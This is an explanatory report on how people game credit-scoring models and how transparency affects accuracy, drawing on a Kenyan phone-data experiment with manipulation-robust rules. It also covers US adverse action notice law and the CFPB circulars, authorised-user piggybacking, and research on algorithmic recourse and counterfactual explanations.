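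Participants in the secret group knew only the target and the reward. The others saw the formula in plain language, for example 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. They also had a calculator with sliders that showed what different amounts of calling and texting would earn. Nobody who had seen a rule for a target later received a secret challenge for that target.

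Making more calls does not raise anyone's income, so all of these reactions were gaming and none were improvement.

### A rule that expects people to react

The robust rule starts from a prediction of how each person will respond:

$$x^*_{ik} = x_{ik} + \frac{\gamma_i \beta_k}{c_k}$$

$x_{ik}$ is how much person $i$ does of behaviour $k$ when there is no reward for it, and $x^*_{ik}$ is how much they do once the rule applies. $\beta_k$ is the weight, the number of points the rule gives for each unit of the behaviour. $c_k$ is how hard the behaviour is to change, and $\gamma_i$ is the person's skill at gaming. The formula assumes that the difficulty of a change grows with the square of its size, so the second ten extra texts are more trouble than the first ten. This assumption fitted the data fairly well, though people seemed to react less to deductions than to rewards.

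The estimator then chooses the weights that will give the most accurate scores after everyone has responded:

$$\min_{\alpha, \beta} \sum_i \left( y_i - \alpha - \sum_k \beta_k x^*_{ik} \right)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the score the person ought to get and $\alpha$ is a starting score that everyone receives. Ordinary regression minimises the same expression with $x_{ik}$ in place of $x^*_{ik}$, which amounts to assuming that nobody will react to the rule. The researchers did not know each person's exact skill when they set the rule, so they averaged over the range they had estimated. They also limited both kinds of rule to three behaviours, partly so that people could read the formula on a small phone.

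With two behaviours, gaming raises a person's score by

$$\gamma_i \left( \frac{\beta_1^2}{c_1} + \frac{\beta_2^2}{c_2} \right)$$

The weights are squared because a larger weight makes people change their behaviour more and also earns them more points for each unit of change. Halving a weight therefore removes three quarters of the points that people can gain by gaming that behaviour. Gaming makes the scores less accurate because people differ in skill, so skilled people score higher than equally deserving people who are worse at it. If everyone were equally skilled, the lender could subtract the same number of points from every score and lose no accuracy.

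A simplified version of one of the paper's simulations shows how the weights change. Suppose a lender scores people on texts and calls, and the most accurate weights without gaming are 1.4 for texts and 1 for calls. The two habits vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Half the applicants never react to the rule. The other half change their habits in response, with the difficulty of doing so set at 0.5 for texts and 4 for calls. The table gives squared errors, excluding the error that no rule could avoid. They are calculated after the lender has adjusted the starting score for the average effect of gaming.

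| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Points a gamer gains | Added error if nobody games | Added error if half do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.4 | 1 | 4.17 | 0 | 4.35 |
| Robust rule | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Texts left out | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.96 | 1.98 |

The robust rule cuts the weight on texts by more than half and the weight on calls by only an eighth. It is less accurate than ordinary regression if nobody games the rule, but much more accurate if half the applicants do. Leaving texts out also prevents most of the gaming, but loses the information in the texts of people who never react to the rule.

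The rules for income in Kenya changed in a similar way. The ordinary rule deducted 0.395 shillings for each text sent, and added 0.065 for each text received and 0.625 for each call made. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 for each text sent, added nothing for texts received, and still added 0.542 for each call made. It also deducted 0.121 for each text sent or received in the evening, because evening texting is somewhat harder to manipulate.

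Companies more often deal with gaming by keeping the rule secret and retraining the model when it stops working. In another of the paper's simulations, retraining made the weight on the most easily changed behaviour swing between about 3 and about 0, because each new rule was fitted to people's behaviour under the last one, as if that behaviour would not change. People could hardly plan around such a rule. A robust rule can stay in place longer because it already accounts for the behaviour it will cause, at least as long as that behaviour remains equally hard to change.

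### What people did when they saw the rule

Participants who saw a rule for income made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts that week, which is what the rule rewarded. Participants who knew only that they should look like high earners made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts. None of these four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the same pattern appears across all the targets. When people saw the rule, 75% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction, compared with 39% when they didn't see it.

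So knowing what the decision-maker was looking for did not help participants much. Their ideas about how high earners use their phones apparently didn't match the correlations in the data.

Björkegren and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing what the app paid each person with what it should have paid given that person's actual income, intelligence or other target characteristic. The table shows the typical size of the gap (the root mean squared error), averaged over all the targets.

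| Rule | Kept secret | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the ordinary rule increased the error by 23%. Moving from a secret ordinary rule to a published robust one would increase it by only 9.3%, which is the paper's estimate of the error that transparency adds. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, put the figure at about 8%. Compared with keeping the robust rule secret, publishing it increases the error by about 11%.

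When both rules were public, the robust rule was more accurate than the ordinary one. The difference was statistically significant for all targets together (p = 0.021) but not for income alone (p = 0.495). Participants also earned less under the robust rule, an average of $3.54 a week compared with $3.96 under the published ordinary rule.

A lender might want to estimate the loss from publishing its rule beforehand. The researchers forecast a loss of 9.8% for the robust rule using only the earlier stages of the experiment, which was very close to the result. Their model did much worse for the ordinary rule, predicting an error of $7.78 once participants could see the rule, when the actual error was $4.64. A lender that relied on this forecast to decide whether to publish its existing rule would have been far too pessimistic.

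Simpler precautions may also work. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulated an ordinary rule for income that could use only the half of the behaviours that were hardest to change. According to their model, publishing the unrestricted ordinary rule would give an error of $3.88, the restricted one $3.60 and the robust one $3.59. Leaving out the easily gamed behaviours therefore reduced the error almost as much as using the robust rule. For intelligence, the restricted rule was slightly worse than the published unrestricted one.

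### How far the numbers carry

The payments were small but not unrealistic for this market, where a typical digital loan at the time was about $5. Participants could also keep the money, while a borrower has to repay a loan. Someone applying for a much larger loan would have reason to go to more trouble, and would have more than a week to learn what works and share it with others. But odd phone habits are easier to keep up for a week than for the months or years that many credit histories cover.

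The transparent group had unusually good information: a calculator and an exact formula based on at most three behaviours. A real lender's model may use hundreds of features, and disclosing only the main ones would probably cause less gaming but also help applicants less. The secret group's rules were new and used only briefly. Real lenders' rules leak, as the case of the 30 SIM cards shows, so a lender that publishes its rules may be giving up much less secrecy than the researchers did.

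A more serious problem is that the rules were not very accurate to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. The intelligence challenge was meant to pay $10 to people who scored above the median on a reasoning test and nothing to the rest, so paying everyone $5 would have been wrong by $5 each time. The ordinary rule did barely better, with an error of $4.97 in the data from weeks without incentives. A credit model that is much better at separating good borrowers from bad ones has more accuracy to lose, and the percentages from Kenya are little guide to how much it would lose.

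The choice of targets probably made gaming look more harmful than it usually is. Björkegren and colleagues preferred targets for which the ordinary and robust rules differed noticeably, and they acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to manipulation. They also checked the results using only participants whom they had never paid to change the behaviours in the rule. In this group, the robust rule was still more accurate than the ordinary one when both were public. But the ordinary rule had a larger error when secret ($5.12) than when revealed ($4.68), so revealing it no longer made it less accurate. The $5.12 estimate is very imprecise, but the result makes the 23% figure look less secure than the robust rule's advantage.

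The experiment also left out the possible benefits of openness. Björkegren and colleagues say their model does not cover behaviour that itself affects the outcome the decision-maker cares about, so it leaves out real improvement. Even gaming can improve accuracy if the people who deserve a high score find it easiest to game, since their reaction then helps to identify them, but the paper shows this only in simulations.

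In 2025 the authors knew of no other work that had built such a robust rule and tested it on people with a real incentive to game it, so the estimates of 23% and 9.3% come from a single experiment. Older field studies measured how people reacted to rules for public benefits but did not test a robust alternative. In Colombia, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that after local officials learned the formula for eligibility for social programmes, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also reported anecdotes of families hiding assets and "borrowing and lending children". Because the officials knew the formula, the 7% figure does not show what applicants would have done if they alone had learned it.

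In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer. They only had to give a false answer, whereas the participants in Nairobi had to change what their phones recorded. A lender or authority that can check its data therefore risks less by publishing its criteria than one that relies on what applicants report.

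## Reasons for refusal in US credit

US lenders buy a credit report on the applicant from one of three national credit bureaus, which collect records of borrowing and repayment. They usually also buy a score that the company FICO has calculated from such a report, and they rarely rely on the applicant's own account of their debts. FICO is legally allowed to keep its formulas secret, and does, but a lender that refuses someone must by law give its main reasons. A borrower can therefore learn a little about the decision rule before applying and somewhat more after a refusal.

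### What a borrower can find out before applying

FICO publishes the broad weights behind its scores: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, 10% for new credit and 10% for the mix of credit types. These weights are enough for general advice, such as to pay on time and keep card balances low, but people cannot use them to work out how many points a particular step will earn. FICO's consumer guide *What's in my FICO® Scores?* warns that the importance of each category varies from person to person.

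*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes a credit scoring model built by staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. To imitate industry practice, the model sorts people into three groups and scores each group with its own formula, or "scorecard". People with one or two accounts go on the "thin" scorecard. The rest go on the "dirty" scorecard if they have been at least 90 days late on an account, have a public record such as a bankruptcy, or have more than $50 of debt in collection. Everyone else goes on the "clean" scorecard. Someone who opens a third account therefore moves to a different formula, and they cannot tell from a single set of percentages whether their score will rise or fall. Points also change in steps, so a small improvement may not raise the score.

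Borrowers can see their own credit records more easily than the rule used to judge them. Each of the three bureaus must give them a free copy of their credit report every year, although the report does not include the score.

Borrowers can also ask a lender what it would offer them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator in this area, covers this case in its official commentary on the lending rules, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender may treat the question as a simple enquiry if it quotes the terms the person could get. But if the lender evaluates the person's details and says it would not approve a loan, it has refused an application and must give the person a notice. A borrower can therefore sometimes get reasons without making a full application.

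### What a lender must say after a refusal

Two laws govern the adverse action notice, which a lender must send when it refuses credit or worsens a borrower's terms. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which the CFPB implements through Regulation B, entitles the applicant to the lender's specific principal reasons. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either state the reasons or explain how to get them. It cannot simply say that the applicant scored too low or did not meet its internal standards.

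The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. According to the CFPB's commentary, a lender must disclose a factor like "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to give a set number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. Nor does the lender have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Most people could guess that, but "number of accounts" might mean too many or too few.

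Some lenders score an application first and then have an employee review it. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons in the refusal notice must come from the score alone. An applicant who fixes everything in the notice may then reach the review and fail for reasons that were not in it.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a separate notice when a lender bases its refusal on a credit report. The lender must identify the bureau and disclose any credit score it used, along with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. Employers, landlords and insurers who use these reports have similar duties. The score factors do not replace the ECOA reasons, because a lender may have considered information outside the score, such as the applicant's income.

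In 1976, Congress amended ECOA to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A Senate report from that year, later quoted by the CFPB in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), called the requirement "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination, because lenders who knew they would have to explain a refusal would be less likely to discriminate. The Senate also wanted to educate applicants so they could try to improve their credit standing or correct mistakes in the lender's information, and it expected more competition among lenders. The last two aims depend on applicants learning something useful from the reasons, so it matters how lenders choose them.

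### How lenders choose the reasons

Most refused applicants lose points on several features. The lender has to decide which losses mattered most and translate them into reason codes, which are short standard statements such as "too many recent applications". To compare the losses, it needs a benchmark, and different benchmarks can give different reasons.

Suppose a lender with mostly young customers uses this scorecard and approves anyone with at least 180 points:

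| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | None: 100; one: 70; two or more: 20 |
| Share of card limits in use | Under 10%: 80; 10–50%: 45; over 50%: 15 |
| Age of oldest account | Over 15 years: 90; 5–15 years: 45; under 5 years: 25 |
| Credit applications in the past year | None: 35; one or two: 25; three or more: 10 |

An applicant has made one late payment (70 points), uses 30% of her card limits (45), opened her oldest account three years ago (25) and has applied for credit three times this year (10). She gets 150 points in total. The lender refuses her and plans to give two reasons.

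| Feature | Her points | Maximum | Lost against maximum | Average of all applicants | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 70 | 100 | 30 | 90 | **20** |
| Share of limits in use | 45 | 80 | **35** | 50 | 5 |
| Age of oldest account | 25 | 90 | **65** | 35 | 10 |
| Credit applications | 10 | 35 | 25 | 27 | **17** |

Her main problems are the age of her oldest account and her card balances when she is measured against the maximum, but her late payment and recent applications when she is measured against the average. Hardly any of this lender's customers have a 15-year-old account, so nearly all of them lose a lot of points on account age. Comparing her with the average allows for this and shows how she differs from other applicants.

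The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant with the average for all applicants, as in the table. The other compares her with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. A lender may use another method if it gives substantially similar results, but comparing her with the maximum would not do so here.

Even the two official methods can rank the reasons differently. If applicants who barely passed averaged 84, 45, 30 and 26 points on the four features, she fell short of them by 14, 0, 5 and 16, so her recent applications come first and her late payment second. FICO tells consumers that the first factor on their list affected their score most, but which factor that is depends on which applicants they are compared with.

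The choice also affects what she does next. Cutting her card balances to below 10% of her limits would add 35 points and bring her to 185, enough for approval, but neither official method would put balances among her top two reasons. A year without new applications would bring her only to 175. So the lender can follow the rules and still not tell her what may be the quickest way to get a loan.

A machine-learned model makes the calculation harder because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. One common approach is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors. It starts with a benchmark applicant and replaces the benchmark's features with the real applicant's, one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. Since the changes depend on the order of replacement, the method averages over every possible order:

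$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

$\phi_i$ is the share of the change assigned to feature $i$, $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is the set of features already replaced, and $v(S)$ is the model's score after those replacements.

Suppose a model deducts 10 points for a late payment, nothing for high balances, and 50 points for both together. An applicant with both is compared with a benchmark applicant who has neither. If the late payment is counted first, she loses 10 points for it and then 40 for the balances. If the balances are counted first, she loses nothing for them and then 50 for the late payment. The averages, 30 points for the late payment and 20 for the balances, are fair shares of the blame in a certain sense, but they do not measure what she would gain from a change. She would recover 40 points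 by paying off the balances.

For a simple scorecard like the one above, a feature's Shapley value is the difference between the applicant's points and the benchmark's, so the lender still has to choose a benchmark. If five features all measure recent borrowing, their effect may be split so that none appears among the top four reasons, unless the lender groups them first. Twenty features can be replaced in more than two quintillion orders, so software often has to estimate the average. Other methods fit a simpler model that imitates the real one for applicants similar to the person refused, and take the reasons from that model.

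### The CFPB's circulars and what the law requires now

The CFPB warned in a footnote to its 2022 circular that these after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. The circular's main point was that a lender may not use an algorithm for credit decisions if it cannot give specific and accurate reasons for them. A lender cannot defend itself by saying that its system is too complex for it to understand.

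A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with vague reasons. Regulation B's sample notices include a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders might be tempted to tick the closest one. The CFPB said this was not enough if the real reason was something else. For instance, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, as would "purchasing history" if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped. The circular cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs, which few cardholders would have expected.

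The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars, each on May 12, 2025, according to its official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day. In its notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the CFPB said that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB did not dispute their content or conclusions.

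Lenders still had a duty to give reasons after the withdrawal, because the circulars were policy statements that interpreted Regulation B and created no obligations of their own. The official commentary still requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored, including all the principal ones, and it has no exception for machine learning. In late 2026, a lender that uses a complex model must therefore give applicants the same specific and accurate reasons as any other lender. Such a lender has less reason to expect the CFPB to pursue it over a vague notice, but state attorneys general and other federal regulators can also enforce the law.

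The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but according to its summary on the page for *12 CFR Part 1002*, the changes concerned other matters. The most important one removed liability for disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking policy disadvantages a protected group without a good enough justification. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* gives the effective date as July 21, 2026. Removing this liability makes the notices less useful for their original purpose of fighting discrimination. An applicant might learn from a notice that a lender counts length of residence, and suspect that this excludes many recent immigrants, but on the CFPB's reading of ECOA, the effect alone would not give the applicant a claim.

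### Renting a stranger's credit history

FICO's secrecy has not prevented gaming. The best-documented example arose from a rule meant to make credit fairer. In the 1970s, many married women could not get credit because lenders had reported couples' joint accounts in the husband's name only. Since 1975, Regulation B has required lenders to report an account for both spouses if one is an authorised user, someone who may use the account without being liable for its debts. Lenders must also consider that history when the spouse applies for credit. In Cofone and Strandburg's terms, this was error correction, because the wives had often helped manage the accounts.

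However, lenders generally reported all authorised users without saying which ones were spouses. Scoring companies could not tell spouses from other users, so FICO gave all these accounts the same weight as a person's own. The account's entire history also appeared in the new user's file at once, including the years before they joined. From 2007, companies sold places on strangers' accounts. The buyer paid a fee, part of which went to the account holder, and got the credit history but no card or account number.

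Avery and colleagues at the Federal Reserve studied this practice, known as piggybacking, with a national sample of about 300,000 credit records from 2003 and 2004. They simulated adding an old account with a good payment record to people's files. The gains could be large, especially for people with few accounts or short histories, and the researchers concluded that piggybacking could improve access to credit without making anyone more creditworthy. Because the records predate the trade, the study shows what buyers stood to gain but not how many people bought a place or how often they defaulted. Over a third of the people the Federal Reserve's model could score had at least one authorised-user account. This weakens the evidence from the ratings agency Fitch, which had found such accounts in the files of high-scoring borrowers who defaulted on mortgages.

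For most people, authorised-user accounts contained some real information about risk, which the obvious remedy of ignoring them would have discarded. When the researchers rebuilt their model without these accounts, most scores changed little, but the model became slightly less accurate. Authorised users also tended to have better scores on VantageScore, a rival to FICO that did not count the accounts.

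FICO chose to give authorised-user accounts less weight in a revised model. The robust rule in the Kenyan experiment similarly reduced the weight on easily gamed behaviour without always dropping it. Like that rule, FICO's change also disadvantages people who were not gaming the score, such as a student whose parents added her to their card so that she could build a credit history.

### Whether seeing a score helps people repay

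Information about a score can also encourage real improvement. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a field experiment that tested this with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. The lender, Sallie Mae, sent some of them quarterly emails about logging on to its website to view their FICO score (NBER, *Borrowers Aware of FICO Scores Are Less Likely to Be Over-due*, 2019). These borrowers made fewer late payments, and their scores rose.

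Paying on time is both the behaviour lenders care about and the largest item in the score, so this was an improvement in the sense used here. The experiment is good evidence that drawing attention to a score can change behaviour, but not that the change is big, since even a tiny effect can be statistically significant with 400,000 people. The emails may also have worked partly as reminders about the loan. These people already had credit, whereas someone who has just been refused may have more reason to act on the information but less money to do it with.

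### How well the system meets the four conditions

The US system is strongest at letting people see their own records, but even this protection depends on where the lender gets its data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that borrowers refused because of their rental history have different rights depending on how the lender obtained it. A free credit bureau report is little help if the information that led to the refusal came from another source.

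From January 1, 2027, Colorado will go further by requiring banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data it used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This should close much of the gap for people who have been turned down, but it will not help applicants check the data before they apply.

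People can also abuse the right to complain. The CFPB received 6.6 million consumer complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers when it changed its complaint portal (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). The totals do not show how many complaints were unfounded, but a large number of unfounded complaints could make it harder for someone with a real error in their file to get attention. A lender that removes accurate records to save trouble will also make scores less reliable for everyone.

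Borrowers know much less about the rule. They know which habits generally matter, but not how many points each is worth, the lender's cut-off or what else the lender considers. They can pay on time and reduce their balances if they have the money, but they can only wait for an account to get older. The notice does not have to distinguish between reasons that borrowers can act on and those that only change with time.

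Payment history and debt are likely to matter in almost any credit score, so general advice about them remains useful for years. More exact advice is less reliable. FICO says that different lenders may use different versions of its score, and that it recalculates a score from the current file each time a lender requests it. Someone who spends a year fixing the problems listed in one lender's notice may find that the next lender uses a different version, gets its data from a different bureau and sets a higher cut-off.

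## Whether a stated reason can be acted on

A lender may truthfully tell a borrower that it refused her because her oldest account is too new, but all she can do is wait for the account to age. She has no recourse, meaning no change she can make that would turn the refusal into an approval. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse precisely enough for a lender to check whether each applicant its model refuses has any.

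### Finding the cheapest change

The test looks for the cheapest allowed change that wins approval:

$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = +1$$

$x$ is the applicant's current features, $a$ is a change to them, and $f$ is the model, which gives $+1$ for approval. $A(x)$ is the set of allowed changes. It excludes changes to fixed facts such as age and past events, and it lets some features change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. For linear models, Ustun and colleagues solve the problem with integer programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of discrete choices. Each search took less than a tenth of a second per person in their experiments. If the search finds no solution, this proves that no allowed change would lead to approval.

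Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 0 on this formula:

$$\text{score} = 20 + 2s - 0.5u - 45d$$

The variable $s$ is savings in thousands of dollars, capped at 10, and $u$ is the percentage of the card limit in use. $d$ is 1 for anyone who has ever defaulted on a loan and 0 for everyone else. Nora and Ben each have a card limit of $5,000, and the cost of a change is the extra money they would need.

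| | Savings | Card limit in use | Ever defaulted | Score | Best score within reach | Cheapest route to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | $1,000 | 70% | No | −13 | 40 | Pay $1,300 off the card |
| Ben | $8,000 | 10% | Yes | −14 | −5 | None |

Nora earns one point for every $100 she pays off her card, but only one for every $500 she saves. Paying off $1,300 lowers her card use to 44% and raises her score to exactly 0. Ben has almost the same score and much healthier finances. But even if he cleared his card and saved the full $10,000, he would be five points short, as would anyone else who had ever defaulted. Publishing the full formula would still leave Ben with no way to get a loan from this lender, although he would know to apply elsewhere.

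The lender could give Ben recourse by lowering the pass mark to −5, which he could reach with $2,500. It could also count only recent defaults, so he would qualify after waiting.

Nora's advice is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that decision-makers give people such statements. Ustun and colleagues object that the original method may suggest changing something a person can't change, and that when it finds no usable change, one may still exist.

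### How many people have no recourse

Ben's problem also appeared when Ustun and colleagues trained models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, varying a setting that pushes a model to use fewer features. This hardly affected accuracy, but the models with fewer features left some people with no recourse, because of a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted. Recourse also became harder for those who still had it. Under the model with the most features, the median person had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles, such as from the 50th to the 70th, compared with 39 percentiles under the model with the fewest.

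In another test, they trained a model on data that excluded everyone under 35, because lenders' records tend to under-represent young adults. The median young adult then needed a shift of 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, counted the refused applicants without recourse in three public lending datasets. They used logistic regression (a linear model) and two methods that combine many decision trees.

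| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (FICO) | 5,842 | 22.2% | 31.3% | 53.1% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 28.6% | 11.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 0.2% | 11.5% |

The differences within each row suggest that the share depends heavily on the lender's choice of model. The figures probably understate the problem, because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, such as becoming younger. Someone who would have to double her income to be approved still counts as having recourse.

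*Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) describes a check that works for any type of model. It lists the combinations of features a person could reach and runs the model on each one. If the list is incomplete and the model approves none of the combinations on it, the result is inconclusive, and the check flags the person as possibly having no recourse. A lender could therefore find people like Ben before it starts using a model.

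Lenders may have good reason to keep some features that people can't change. Ustun and colleagues note that such features can make a model more accurate and harder to manipulate. But if a slightly different model would be almost as accurate and give everyone recourse, as in the credit card data, the lender has little excuse for not using it.

Someone who cannot act on a stated reason may still be able to contest the decision. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), a rejected job applicant learns that she would have got an interview if she had been three years younger. She cannot change her age, but she may have good grounds to challenge the decision.

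### Reasons that cannot lead to approval

Lenders often choose the reasons in a refusal letter with SHAP, which uses Shapley values, or LIME, which fits a simple model around the applicant's case. Cheon and colleagues tested whether these reasons could help applicants get a loan. They gave each feature a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. If someone with three loans would be approved with two or none, but not with one, the score for the number of loans is two thirds.

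The SHAP and LIME lists each gave up to four reasons for an applicant's refusal. With logistic regression on the home equity data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists included no feature that the applicant could change to win approval without changing anything else. This is a strict standard, because 59% of the refused applicants had no such feature. They either had no recourse or had to change several things at once. But among the other 41%, the SHAP lists included a useful feature for just over half, and the LIME lists for fewer than one in five. Removing unchangeable features from the SHAP lists only reduced the failures from 77.3% to 70.3%.

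Naming the right feature may not be enough either. In another experiment, an applicant using 99% of her available credit would have been approved at 66%, refused at 55%, and approved again below about 50%. Another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, could gain approval by changing his income only if he earned at least $581 less. The researchers trained these XGBoost models without requiring them to count more income or less debt in an applicant's favor. A lender can impose that requirement, and then reducing a balance can never by itself hurt an applicant's chances.

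Cheon and colleagues suggest giving reasons only to people who can use them, and reporting cases without recourse to the developers or regulators. US lenders could hardly adopt the first part unchanged, since the law entitles every refused applicant to the principal reasons. Withholding reasons would also deprive people like Ben of information that might lead them to suspect discrimination or an error. It seems better to give them the reasons and tell them plainly that nothing they can do will change the outcome under the current model.

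### Changes in the data and actions in life

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that even a correct list of changes may be poor advice, because people cannot change one feature at a time. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to five times her years in her current job, and requires a total of 60. She earns $45,000 and has been there two years, which gives 55, so the lender advises her to earn $5,000 more. She finds a new job that pays $52,000, but her years in the job go back to zero and her total falls to 52. If she had stayed in her old job another year without a raise, she would have reached 60.

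The advice was correct about the model but ignored how its features are connected in her life. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore proposed recommending actions and working out their effects on all the features, instead of describing a better set of features. This requires a model of cause and effect. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) points out that advice can respect general limits and causal links and still be unworkable in a person's circumstances.

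In one demonstration by Ustun and colleagues, the list of changes for a 28-year-old strangely included erasing a past late payment and raising the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from none to one. The researchers had fixed only age and number of dependants, so the program could change anything else in the person's history.

Someone also has to decide which changes count as easy. Barocas and colleagues note that one lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, but neither figure measures how hard the change is for a given applicant. To judge that, the lender would have to know about her health, family and plans. They call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to give advice that respects her choices.

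Lenders can also use the power to choose in their own interests. An applicant may have several routes to a loan, some at higher interest rates, and the lender could recommend the one that earns it the most. Offering several routes or an interactive calculator would leave the choice to the applicant, but it might also reveal enough for outsiders to reconstruct the model. Barocas and colleagues want lenders at least to disclose how they select their reasons. They also suggest considering a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's duty to act in a client's best interests.

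Such a duty would address self-serving advice, but not the lender's ignorance of applicants' lives. Their suggestion to study which steps worked for earlier applicants seems more promising for the second problem, because it would show which changes people in similar positions had managed to make.

### Advice that expires

Much useful advice takes months or years to follow, and circumstances may change in the meantime. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated this delay by keeping the model fixed while features such as income followed a trend. They compared three standard methods of generating advice, each at two settings, with their own, which forecasts the trend. The table shows how often the advice worked on one loan dataset.

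| When the person completes the change | Standard methods | Forecasting method |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 78–92% | 82% |
| After 10 time steps | 39–65% | 89% |
| After 50 time steps | 7–39% | 72% |

The 72% figure varied widely between runs. Forecasting also helps only if the forecast is good. On another dataset, the standard methods lost at most 11 percentage points over the same period. Banks do not publish records of people who reapply, so the researchers invented the trends, and the table does not show how quickly real advice goes out of date. Asking for new advice on returning does not fully solve the problem, because that advice also takes time to follow.

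In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) similarly criticise earlier methods for ignoring that a person's unrecorded circumstances may have changed by the second decision. They develop a way to learn the effects of advice from records of the same people before and after they acted on it, and banks hold this sort of data.

Advice can also stop working because many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active there, many may use tools that generate the activity automatically. Once the company retrains its model on their data, GitHub activity counts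 for little and the model rejects them again.

In an experiment based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed two common types of advice fell by nearly 80% after the model was retrained. Advice that made people better qualified worked as well after retraining as before. The researchers had deliberately made a sign of ability easier to change than ability itself, so the 80% drop shows how badly such advice can fail, not how badly it usually does.

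They also constructed a case in which real improvement doesn't help applicants. The company advises its least independent applicants to take a degree, so graduates become weaker on average, and the retrained model rejects even those who earned the degree. However, advice to improve kept working in all of their experiments.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) shows that when places are limited, people can follow a model's advice and still be refused, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a lender can fund only 20 loans and the 20 best applicants all score 60 or more. It tells 30 refused applicants to reach 60, and they all do. Now 50 people meet the old standard and the lender must refuse 30 of them. Jabbari accounts for this by choosing whom to advise and giving them higher, individual targets. These can make the advice more reliable, but people have to do more to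 meet them.

### Whether advice encourages gaming

Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that advice can harm a borrower if it helps her get a loan she is still unlikely to repay. They suggest leaving out of the advice any steps that improve the prediction but probably not her ability to repay. They also point out that, despite fears of gaming, US law is meant to teach applicants how to get credit, and credit bureaus offer simulators that show how a score would change.

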